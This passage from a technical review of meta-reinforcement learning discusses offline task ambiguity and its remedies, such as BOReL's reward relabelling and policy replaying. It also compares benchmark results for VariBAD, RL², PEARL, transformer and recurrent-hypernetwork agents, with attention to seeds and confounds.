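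In the experiments, a meta-episode consisted of several consecutive episodes, and relabelling replaced either the first or the last half of them with episodes from another task. With two episodes, the encoder could therefore receive a visit to the wrong goal followed by a visit to the right one, much like the data an agent produces while it is still searching. Dorfman and colleagues call off-policy VariBAD with either remedy BOReL (Bayesian Offline Reinforcement Learning).

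### Results in seven domains

Before testing BOReL in seven simulated domains, they predicted where ambiguity would be a problem. The appendices of an earlier version of the paper, *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020), give the number of training tasks.

| Domain | What the agent has to find out | Training tasks | Do trained agents share identifying steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | The goal cell | 21 | No |
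| Semi-circle | The goal's position | 80 | No |
| Ant-Semi-circle | The goal's position, with a four-legged robot | 80 | No |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | The target speed | 100 | Yes |
| Reacher-Image | The target of a two-joint arm, from camera images | 50 | Yes |
| Wind | The strength and direction of a constant wind | 40 | Yes |
| Escape-Room | The position of the only opening in a round wall | 60 | No |

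In the first five domains, tasks differ in their rewards, so reward relabelling applies. In Wind and Escape-Room, tasks differ in their transitions, so policy replaying is needed. Without these remedies, performance was poor in the four domains marked "No" and changed little in the other three, as predicted.

The cause was visible in the decoder's predictions on the semicircle. Without relabelling, the agent believed that the goal was at the first point of the semicircle it reached, as was the case in most of the logs. With relabelling, the predicted goal started spread over the whole semicircle and narrowed as the agent searched.

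With its remedies, BOReL clearly outperformed methods based on posterior sampling, including a version of PEARL that trained online rather than on recorded data. On the semicircle, it learned the same search strategy as online VariBAD. In Wind, however, Dorfman and colleagues attribute BOReL's advantage to PEARL updating its belief only after a whole episode, and they expect a version that updated after every step to do as well. All results are averages of three training runs.

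The four-legged robot's data also relied on known rewards. The standard algorithm could not find the sparse goal, so the researchers collected the data with a dense reward based on the distance to the goal and swapped in the sparse reward afterwards. They then varied where the data-collecting agents started, while the test always began from one fixed position:

| Starting positions in the data | Return with BOReL | Return with BOReL and conservative Q-learning |
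|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
| The same region without the semicircle | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
| One fixed position | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

Relabelling can change the rewards in the logs, but it cannot add places that no agent visited. When starting positions varied, some agents began on the semicircle or crossed it on the way to their goals, but with a fixed start, probably no recorded agent travelled along it. The agent trained on the fixed-start data still learned to search for the goal, though its returns were much lower. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support, added between 4 and 14 points, while varied starting positions added about 70.

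### Why online training avoids the problem

Dorfman and colleagues describe MDP ambiguity as specific to offline meta-reinforcement learning. In online training, the agent's changing policy may lead it to states that distinguish the tasks, or researchers can steer it there. In the two-circle case, an agent that cannot tell A from B may walk to the blue circle in both, and its visits in B produce the missing data. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning also avoids the problem because all its data come from one MDP.

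Their online experiments support this. Off-policy VariBAD without relabelling matched the original's final performance on the gridworld, semicircle and cheetah speed tasks with much less data. Sparse rewards still make exploration hard in online training, which is the problem HyperX's bonuses address.

Relabelling can also be useful online, where its purpose is to save data. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Peng and Gangwani, 2021) reuses each trajectory in the tasks where it would help the agent adapt. In one example, a robot must find which of four corners is its goal, and each task has a penalty zone in the goal's quadrant. A trajectory that hovers over the blue task's penalty zone earns −58 in that task and −20 in the others. A rule that reuses trajectories where they earn the most would not assign it to the blue task, even though the trajectory immediately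 identifies that task. The paper's method does assign it there, because it chooses tasks by the return after adaptation. BOReL relabels trajectories with another task chosen at random.

### Encoders that learn the behaviour

Later researchers have concentrated on the encoder's tendency to recognise a task by the behaviour of the agent that recorded it. This causes a context shift: the encoder learns from the logs of specialised agents, but at test time it receives the steps of an agent that is still exploring. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, use an information-theoretic bound from earlier work to separate the two cues. Let $Z$ be the learned task representation, $M$ the task, $X_b$ the recorded states and actions, and $X_t$ the rewards and next states. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another,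 and

$$0 \le I(Z; M) - I(Z; X_t \mid X_b) \le I(Z; X_b).$$

Here $I(Z; X_t \mid X_b)$ is the information the representation $Z$ contains about the rewards and next states once the agent's behaviour is known, and $I(Z; X_b)$ is the information it contains about the behaviour itself. These methods try to raise the first and lower the second.

In the two-circle logs, with deterministic movement, the state and action determine the reward and next state across the combined data, so only the route distinguishes the tasks. A method that filters the route out of the representation therefore removes all information about the task. Such methods can stop an encoder from relying on a misleading cue, but they cannot add task information that the logs lack.

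The method of Qian and colleagues, MetaSTAR, learns a model that predicts how each task unfolds and trains its policy partly on imagined continuations of recorded episodes. Each continuation begins with a stretch of real data from the task, which is meant to reduce MDP ambiguity. This helps only if that stretch contains an identifying step. The tests compared two conditions. In one, the encoder received recorded data from the new task, and in the other it received only what the agent collected itself. The average returns of a point robot with a sparse reward were:

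| Method | Recorded data from the new task | The agent's own data |
|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 28 | 5 |
| UNICORN | 40 | 6 |
| CORRO | 38 | 10 |
| MetaSTAR | 42 | 21 |

With recorded data, all the methods except FOCAL perform almost equally. When the agent has to find its own evidence, all of them lose at least half of their return, although MetaSTAR keeps the most. On goals outside the training range, MetaSTAR's final score was 7, no better than the others. Qian and colleagues did not include BOReL, so it is unclear how their method would compare with simply relabelling the rewards.

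Wang and colleagues deal with the mismatch at test time. Their agent, IDAQ, explores by posterior sampling but updates its belief after an episode only if the episode resembles the recorded data. The test of resemblance that worked best uses the episode's return, so the agent ignores its failures. This protects the encoder from data it cannot interpret but also discards the information in those failures. In the example with ten actions, an agent that guesses independently needs ten attempts on average to find the right action, compared with 5.5 for an agent that never repeats a failed action. On Meta-World's ML1, IDAQ outperformed other online adaptation methods and did at least as well as methods given expert recordings of the new task.

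### Few tasks and expert-only logs

BOReL assumes known reward functions and varied logs. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2023) had neither in *Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations*, where they used ten training tasks in most environments and only recordings of fully trained experts. Their method, GENTLE, first learns a separate model of each task from its log. It then takes states from all the logs, chooses actions with the current policy and uses each task's model to predict the rewards and next states. The encoder trains on both these artificial steps and the real ones.

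In new tasks, a four-legged robot had to run in a hidden direction. After the agent collected one episode of its own, GENTLE scored 464, compared with 126 without the artificial data. Taking three states from other logs for every one from the task's own log worked well. Much larger shares from other logs made training unstable, probably because each model makes more mistakes on states its own log does not cover.

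Those mistakes limit the method in the two-circle case. A model trained only on task A has no data from the yellow circle, so its prediction there is a guess, whereas reward relabelling would use the true value. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GENTLE does not address sparse rewards. They also removed reward relabelling from the version of BOReL they tested, so GENTLE's better results don't show that learned models can replace known rewards.

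### Changes in the representation during training

Many offline methods alternate between updating the encoder and the policy, and each encoder update changes the input that the policy has learned to use. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, call this task representation shift. They prove that performance is certain to improve only if the policy's gain outweighs both the size of this change and the encoder's remaining error. The guarantee is loose because, with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies the change and the error by at least 20,000 times the policy's sensitivity to the representation.

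The experiments tried two or three policy updates per encoder update, and two or three encoder updates per policy update, with eight random seeds for each setting. The best schedule did significantly better than the worst, and updating the encoder less often usually worked better than updating it more often. In the hidden-direction task, training the encoder completely in advance and then freezing it did worse than training it alongside the policy. BOReL trains its encoder in advance, which avoids the shift but may hurt its performance in the same way. In these experiments, the encoder received a recorded trajectory from each new task, so the agent did not have to explore.

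Zhang and colleagues also found that a representation with less tidy clusters of tasks can lead to higher returns. Researchers, including Qian and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, often present tidy clusters as evidence of good task inference. Such clusters would be even weaker evidence with ambiguous logs, because an encoder could produce them by recognising only the agents' routes.

Nakhaei and colleagues make a related criticism of contrastive training, which pushes the representations of different tasks apart. They argue that it separates tasks without capturing how each one works, and that reconstructing single steps can miss long-term effects. They train their encoder to predict several steps ahead in a compressed version of the state. Like the other prediction-based methods, theirs needs logs in which the tasks behave differently somewhere both agents went.

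*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence missing from the logs by giving the agent a description of each training task and each new task. The agent can also refine its estimate of the task as it acts. If the description named the rewarded circle, the agent would not have to infer it. But someone has to describe every new task, while reward relabelling requires extra knowledge only about the training tasks.

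## Benchmark results with and without a model of uncertainty

Agents that collect their own training data seldom face ambiguous logs, so online benchmarks are a better test of whether an explicit belief about the task improves results. The first comparisons favoured VariBAD, but it lost most of its lead when later ones gave agents without a belief a better memory, a better training algorithm or more tuning. Few of these experiments changed only the belief, so it is hard to tell how much of each result comes from handling ambiguity rather than from the rest of the agent.

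### VariBAD and its first rivals

Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with RL², PEARL and two gradient-based methods, E-MAML and ProMP, in six running environments. They trained each method with ten random seeds per environment. In three environments, a cheetah, a four-legged ant or a humanoid must run forward or backward, so each environment has only two tasks. In the other three, the agent does not know the target speed, the ant's goal position or the walking robot's physics, respectively.

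VariBAD and RL² were trained to maximize reward over two episodes, and PEARL over three to five. The researchers tested the agents for five episodes in each new task and cared most about the first episode, when only VariBAD and RL² adapted. VariBAD got more reward than RL² in five environments and about the same in the cheetah speed tasks, and in several environments it came close to an agent that knew the task. PEARL did well only from the third episode. In the cheetah direction task, it acted on one sampled direction at a time and could run the wrong way in its first two episodes. But PEARL needed far fewer training steps because its algorithm reuses old data.

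Zintgraf and colleagues also found that RL² learned more slowly and less stably. They suspect this is because the reinforcement learning loss passes back through its recurrent network, whereas VariBAD's recurrent network learns from prediction alone. This explanation concerns how the networks are trained, not how they handle uncertainty. The researchers also point out that the rewards in all six environments are dense, so a few exploratory actions should be enough to identify the task.

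On Meta-World's ML1, they trained VariBAD with 20 seeds per skill and reported these success rates on new goal positions:

| Method | Episode tested | Reaching | Pushing | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48% | 74% | 12% |
| PEARL | 10 | 38% | 71% | 28% |
| RL² | 10 | 45% | 87% | 24% |
| VariBAD | 1 | 100% | 100% | 29% |

VariBAD was the first method to solve reaching and pushing completely, and it needed only one episode, while the others had ten episodes to adapt. But Zintgraf and colleagues took the results for the other three methods from the original Meta-World paper, so differences in code, tuning and training set-up may explain part of the gap between RL² and VariBAD.

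The pick-and-place score averages 20 runs, of which six learned the skill and 14 learned nothing. If the failed runs scored zero, the six successful ones averaged about 97%. The researchers think the agent explored too little during training to discover how to adapt. Lengthening episodes from 150 to 200 steps helped somewhat, and HyperX later addressed the same problem with exploration bonuses.

### Melo's transformer and the ambiguity of tasks

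In 2022, *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* compared Melo's transformer agent with VariBAD, RL², PEARL and MAML, using three seeds per method. Melo linked the results to how ambiguous each set of tasks was:

| Environment | Ambiguity, according to Melo | VariBAD compared with the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World pushing | High | Ahead |
| Meta-World reaching | Some | Level |
| Ant direction | Some | Level |
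| Cheetah speed | Less | Much slower to learn |
| ML45 training skills | Not stated | Behind, and also behind RL² |

Melo concluded that VariBAD's approach, which gives the policy a measure of its uncertainty, is effective when tasks are ambiguous. Melo also suggested training a transformer with VariBAD's objective as future work.

The paper defines ambiguity as the overlap between the single steps that different tasks produce, but never measures it. One appendix plots steps from the cheetah speed tasks in three dimensions, and steps from neighbouring speeds lie next to each other. Another gives an argument from the reward formulas that one reward fits far more targets in the reaching task than in the cheetah speed tasks. Neither appendix covers the pushing task.

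The same argument from the reward formulas does not support Melo's conclusion. Reaching should be far more ambiguous than the cheetah tasks, but VariBAD had no lead there. The ant direction task should be the least ambiguous, because it has only two directions and the reward depends on the speed in the right one, so a single step of movement distinguishes them. Yet VariBAD did better against the transformer in that task than in the cheetah speed tasks.

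Pushing could still be ambiguous in a way that reaching is not. If its reward depends on the hidden target only through the puck's distance from it, the agent has to move the puck to learn more about the target, whereas in reaching almost every movement of the gripper gives new evidence. This would fit Melo's result. Researchers could easily check it by training a network to predict the target from the first few steps of each task and recording how quickly its error falls.

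Architectural differences could also explain why VariBAD did better on pushing. Melo's agent keeps only recent steps, and its policy receives only the transformer's output. VariBAD's recurrent encoder covers the whole history, and its policy also receives the current state directly. RL² is a closer match for VariBAD because both use a recurrent network and are trained with PPO.

On the ML45 training skills, RL² did better than VariBAD. Melo hypothesizes that predicting rewards and state changes gives the recurrent network "conflicting learning signals". This is hard to reconcile with standard VariBAD, whose encoder receives no gradient from the policy, so the prediction loss cannot conflict with the return there. Predicting rewards could conflict with predicting next states, but Zintgraf and colleagues had turned off state prediction in their settings for pushing.

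The problem could also be limited capacity. With 45 skills, a short latent vector has to encode both the skill and the goal position, and one decoder has to learn 45 reward functions. Melo's ablations changed only the transformer, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Speeds outside the training range

Melo also trained the cheetah on speeds between 0 and 3, then tested it on 20 target speeds between 3 and 4. The transformer clearly beat all the other methods. PEARL, the best of those other methods on the ordinary running tasks, did poorly, and VariBAD's returns were unstable from one episode to the next. Melo took this as a sign that the transformer had learned a robust way of adapting, while the others had memorised parts of the training distribution.

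A belief that is accurate for the training tasks can mislead an agent here. Suppose the target is 3.5 and the cheetah runs at 2.9. Ignoring the small penalty for movement, its reward is −0.6, which fits a target of either 2.3 or 3.5. An agent that learned from training that no target exceeds 3 would conclude that the target is 2.3 and slow down. Its next reward would be −1.2, and no training task fits both rewards. A wrong prior can cause this error even when the agent has enough evidence to identify the task.

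The test also measures more than inference. A cheetah that ignored its rewards and always ran at 3 would lose an average reward of 0.5 per step, or about 100 over an episode of 200 steps. An agent can therefore do fairly well without working out the new target, and one that does may still be unable to run at that speed.

### Tuning the recurrent baseline

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that recurrent agents had often lost because they were poorly implemented. POMDPs are partially observable MDPs, which include meta-reinforcement learning problems. Their agent, like RL², has no belief and no prediction loss. Unlike the usual RL², it learns from old data with an off-policy algorithm, either TD3 or SAC. It also has separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value function, which estimates future reward.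 When the two shared a network, the agent failed to learn the semicircle task, possibly because the value function's gradients overwhelmed the policy's.

The researchers first compared their agent with Dorfman and colleagues' off-policy version of VariBAD, which learns from old data. Their agent earned more reward and learned faster on the semicircle and on a harder version of the wind task. Against the original VariBAD, it did much better in the cheetah direction task but worse with the ant and the humanoid. The researchers were not surprised by these two losses, because off-policy algorithms also did worse than PPO with these robots when the agent knew the direction. They took the learning curves for the original VariBAD and RL² from VariBAD's public code repository instead of rerunning the algorithms.

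The semicircle result is the most relevant to ambiguity, because the agent has to search for a hidden goal with a sparse reward. An agent whose memory was trained only on reward did at least as well as VariBAD. Part of the gap may come from how VariBAD stores its data, since off-policy training can use beliefs computed by an earlier version of the encoder. Ni and colleagues call this staleness, and their agent avoids it by training its memory and policy together. Their agent took about 12 hours per million steps on this task, compared with 2.3 for VariBAD, but used 1 GB of GPU memory instead of 9.5 GB.

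Their ablations show how much the return depends on choices unrelated to task uncertainty. In an ant task with hidden velocity, switching from TD3 to SAC raised the return from 311 to 2,124. In the cheetah speed tasks, training the network on sequences of 400 steps instead of 64 raised the return from −85.2 to −74.6, but in another environment, cutting the length from 64 steps to 5 more than doubled the return.

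They also trained an "oracle" agent that could see the hidden information, but in many cases their recurrent agent got a higher return. They attribute this to the settings, which they had tuned for the recurrent agent and reused for the oracle. Seeing more information cannot lower the best possible return, so these gaps must come from training. A gap between VariBAD and RL² could also come from training.

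In their study of recurrent hypernetworks, Beck and colleagues found this evidence inconclusive. Ni and colleagues had compared their agent with only one task-inference method, VariBAD, and had spent extra computation tuning their agent, including some choices they did not tune for VariBAD. On the running tasks, their agent clearly outperformed VariBAD once, did about as well once and did worse twice. Ni and colleagues did use a single configuration for all tasks in each benchmark, which limits the advantage from tuning but does not remove it.

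### A network that produces the policy's weights

Beck and colleagues then ran a larger comparison with a stronger recurrent agent. In RL², the memory is an input to a policy whose weights stay the same in every task. In a recurrent hypernetwork, the memory determines the weights themselves:

1. A recurrent network processes the history, as in RL².
2. Another layer, the hypernetwork, turns the memory into all the weights of a small policy network.
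3. The policy network receives the current state and outputs an action.

The hypernetwork produces a policy from the agent's history, so the agent can use quite different policies in different tasks. Training is stable only if the hypernetwork is initialized to produce the same policy for every history. Return is the only training signal.

Beck and colleagues compared the recurrent agent with VariBAD plus a hypernetwork and with several methods that learned to predict a task label during training. The recurrent agent never received these labels. Every method had the same amount of training data and the same search over five learning rates, with three seeds for each. For settings they did not tune, Beck and colleagues chose defaults that favoured task inference. A faulty implementation of VariBAD is unlikely, because Shimon Whiteson co-wrote both this study and the VariBAD paper, and Zintgraf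 helped with the code.

| Environment | Result for the recurrent hypernetwork |
|---|---|
| Gridworld with a hidden goal | Highest return and fastest learning |
| Gridworld that shows the goal at the start of each episode | Highest return and fastest learning |
| Gridworld with a reward based on distance to the goal | Highest return and fastest learning |
| Cheetah direction and ant direction | Highest return by a wide margin |
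| Cheetah speed | Highest return by a small margin |
| Walking robot with varying physics | Slightly behind two label-based methods |
| MineCraft maze | Better than VariBAD with a hypernetwork |

The researchers had expected the recurrent hypernetwork to struggle with the walking robot, because the robot's physics varies in many ways and the labels give the parameters directly. On that task, one label-based method learned faster than the recurrent hypernetwork and another reached a slightly higher return. But both label-based methods were among the worst in the cheetah direction task and the gridworlds.

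The gridworld that briefly shows the goal was designed to be hard for an agent trained on reward alone, because return rewards remembering the goal only when the memory leads to better actions, while a label loss immediately rewards remembering it. The recurrent hypernetwork still learned fastest.

In the MineCraft maze, a red or green signal before the first room shows which way to turn after 16 rooms. A correct turn earns a reward of 4 and a wrong turn a reward of −3. VariBAD learned to get through the rooms but did not reliably remember the signal, whereas the recurrent hypernetwork adapted reliably within two episodes. Because the signal identifies the task at the start, the maze tests memory rather than task ambiguity.

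Part of the recurrent hypernetwork's advantage came from giving the policy direct access to the current state. In the plain recurrent agent that Beck and colleagues used as a baseline, the policy received the state only through the memory, while in all the task-inference methods it also received the state directly. Adding this direct connection improved the plain agent. The hypernetwork was still better in most environments, but the two were about equal in the ant direction and cheetah speed tasks. When a task-inference method outperforms a plain recurrent agent, the improvement may therefore come from the connection rather than the belief.

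Beck and colleagues also added a task-inference loss to the recurrent hypernetwork in the gridworld, while keeping the loss on return. This lowered the agent's return, by about the same amount whether the extra loss had a weight of 10% or 50%. They saw the same drop in an agent without a hypernetwork.

This experiment changes the loss but not the network, so it is better evidence about auxiliary losses than comparisons between whole methods are. However, it covers only one environment, and its agent predicted task labels or the weights of a trained policy, whereas VariBAD predicts rewards. VariBAD normally doesn't train its encoder with both of its losses. When Zintgraf and colleagues did so, the results were also mixed.

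### How much three seeds can show

Meta-World results vary so much between seeds that small studies can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In an earlier experiment on ML10's held-out skills, VariBAD with a hypernetwork scored 12.5, 25.7 and 33.6 in three runs, averaging 23.9, while the recurrent hypernetwork averaged 14.2. Beck and colleagues repeated the VariBAD runs with new seeds and got 32.8, 3.3 and 18.9, averaging 18.4. In their own version of the experiment, the recurrent hypernetwork had the higher success rate, 17.2% against 13.9%. They concluded that the variance was too large to rank the methods.

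The six VariBAD scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If both methods vary this much, researchers would need roughly 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.3 points.

Pick-and-place on ML1 is another example. The results of Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that each run of VariBAD has a 30% chance of learning the skill. If so, all three runs in a three-seed study would fail about a third of the time, and at least two would succeed about a fifth of the time. The same method could then score 0% in one paper and more than 60% in another.

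Melo's study and most of the experiments by Beck and colleagues used three seeds. Melo plots 95% confidence intervals, while Beck and colleagues plot 68% intervals, which are about half as wide. A gap between two 68% intervals is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference.

### How long the training data stay

*Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Qian and Liu, 2024) compares PEARL with off-policy VariBAD. "Memory length" here refers to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the agent trains on, not to how far back the agent can remember. With long memory the buffer keeps everything, and with short memory the researchers empty it at the start of each training iteration.

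PEARL's performance depended heavily on the length of its memory. With a short memory, it could guide a simulated ant to hidden goals, but with a long one it could not find the target in the same test task. VariBAD found the target within two episodes either way. Zhang and colleagues explain that old data shift the distribution of task representations, and that PEARL does best when it updates its belief from recent experience.

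They describe their tasks as having sparse rewards, but their formulas give sparse rewards only for a point robot that has to find a goal on a semicircle. The ant's reward depends on its distance from the goal, and the cheetah's on the gap between its speed and the target speed, with an added bonus. With each method's default buffer, the two methods reached similar returns with the ant and the cheetah, but VariBAD's return was much higher with the point robot.

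This pattern fits the theory, because posterior sampling is most wasteful when an agent has to search. But the study has no RL² baseline, so it cannot show whether the agent needs an explicit belief or only a memory and a policy that can search. It also doesn't report the number of seeds.

### Memory across many episodes

In *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) compared their transformer agent, ECET, with RL², VariBAD, PEARL, MAML and Melo's transformer. They used five seeds and, like Melo, trained for 50 million steps on Meta-World. ECET does not maintain a belief over tasks and learns from reward alone.

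The Meta-World version of ECET stores 25 episodes and uses five consecutive steps from each. One transformer summarises each group of five steps. A second combines the 25 summaries into a vector that represents the task, and the policy receives this vector together with the current state. A single transformer over all 125 steps would compare 15,625 pairs of steps, while ECET makes 625 comparisons within episodes and 625 between the summaries.

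On ML1 pushing, the two transformer agents learned the training variations faster than the other methods, including VariBAD, and both exceeded 80% success on new goal positions. In Melo's 2022 study, VariBAD had outperformed Melo's transformer on the same skill. Both studies used VariBAD's published code, and the skill was equally ambiguous in both. VariBAD's earlier lead was therefore probably due at least in part to the seeds or the set-up, and it is weak evidence that a belief helps with ambiguous tasks.

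ECET reached over 80% success on the training skills of ML10 and over 60% on those of ML45. On held-out skills, it reached about 35% on ML10 and 40% on ML45, and METTA has since exceeded 50% on both. The ranking of the methods varied by skill. In the bin-picking task of ML45, ECET succeeded about 30% of the time and VariBAD about 5%, while the other baselines never succeeded. In the door-unlocking task, Melo's transformer reached about 60%, RL² 40% and ECET 30%.

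The ablations by Shala and colleagues again suggest that architecture affects performance. Giving the policy direct access to the current state improved ECET significantly, as it had improved the recurrent agent of Beck and colleagues. Extending the memory of Melo's transformer from 5 steps to 125 made its training less efficient, so a longer history alone did not help. ECET also did worse when one transformer processed all the steps together.

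On pushing, ECET's returns were as high in the first test episode as in later ones, up to the fiftieth. The researchers present this as a strength, since the agent doesn't need a full memory to do well. It also suggests that one episode contains all the evidence the agent needs. If so, the task is a weak test of exploration across episodes.

Other 2025 comparisons that include VariBAD, among them those for GLiBRL and CRAFT, also put it behind newer methods on held-out Meta-World skills.

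### Separating ambiguity from architecture

In the running tasks with dense rewards, how an agent handles uncertainty can explain only a small part of its score. Zintgraf and colleagues plotted VariBAD's belief in the cheetah direction task, and it settled within the first few steps of a 200-step episode. An agent that ran the wrong way at full speed for five steps would lose the reward of ten steps, or 5% of the episode. Better handling of uncertainty cannot gain more than that, so larger gaps between methods have to come from how well the agent learned to run. This applies both to VariBAD's lead over RL² in 2021 and to the recurrent hypernetwork's lead over VariBAD in 2023.

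Tasks with a hidden goal and a sparse reward are more informative, because the agent stays uncertain until it finds the goal:

| Comparison | Task | What differs besides the belief | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariBAD and PEARL, in Zhang and colleagues | Point robot on a semicircle | The encoder and how the agent explores | VariBAD |
| VariBAD and RL², in Zintgraf and colleagues | Gridworld | Which loss trains the recurrent network | Almost equal, and VariBAD is more stable in extra episodes |
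| VariBAD and a tuned recurrent agent, in Ni and colleagues | Semicircle | The tuning and separate recurrent networks | Recurrent agent |
| VariBAD and a recurrent agent, both with hypernetworks, in Beck and colleagues | Gridworld | Which loss trains the recurrent network | Recurrent agent |
| Recurrent agent with and without a task-inference loss, in Beck and colleagues | Gridworld | Nothing | Without the loss |

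The comparison with PEARL supports the idea that an agent should account for its uncertainty when it explores. The agents in the other four rows can all do this, because a recurrent policy trained on return can learn to search without an explicit belief. There, the explicit belief made little difference or came with a lower return. However, the gridworld has only 21 possible goals and a semicircle task can be described by one number, so a recurrent policy without an explicit belief may handle these tasks more easily than a larger set.

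None of these studies varied a task's ambiguity while keeping everything else the same. The semicircle task would be a simple way to do this. If the reward reached 2 units from the goal instead of 0.2, the reward at every point on the semicircle would depend on the distance to the goal, so the agent would no longer have to search. Researchers could train VariBAD and a recurrent agent with the same network at several radii in between and see whether the gap between them grows as the radius shrinks.
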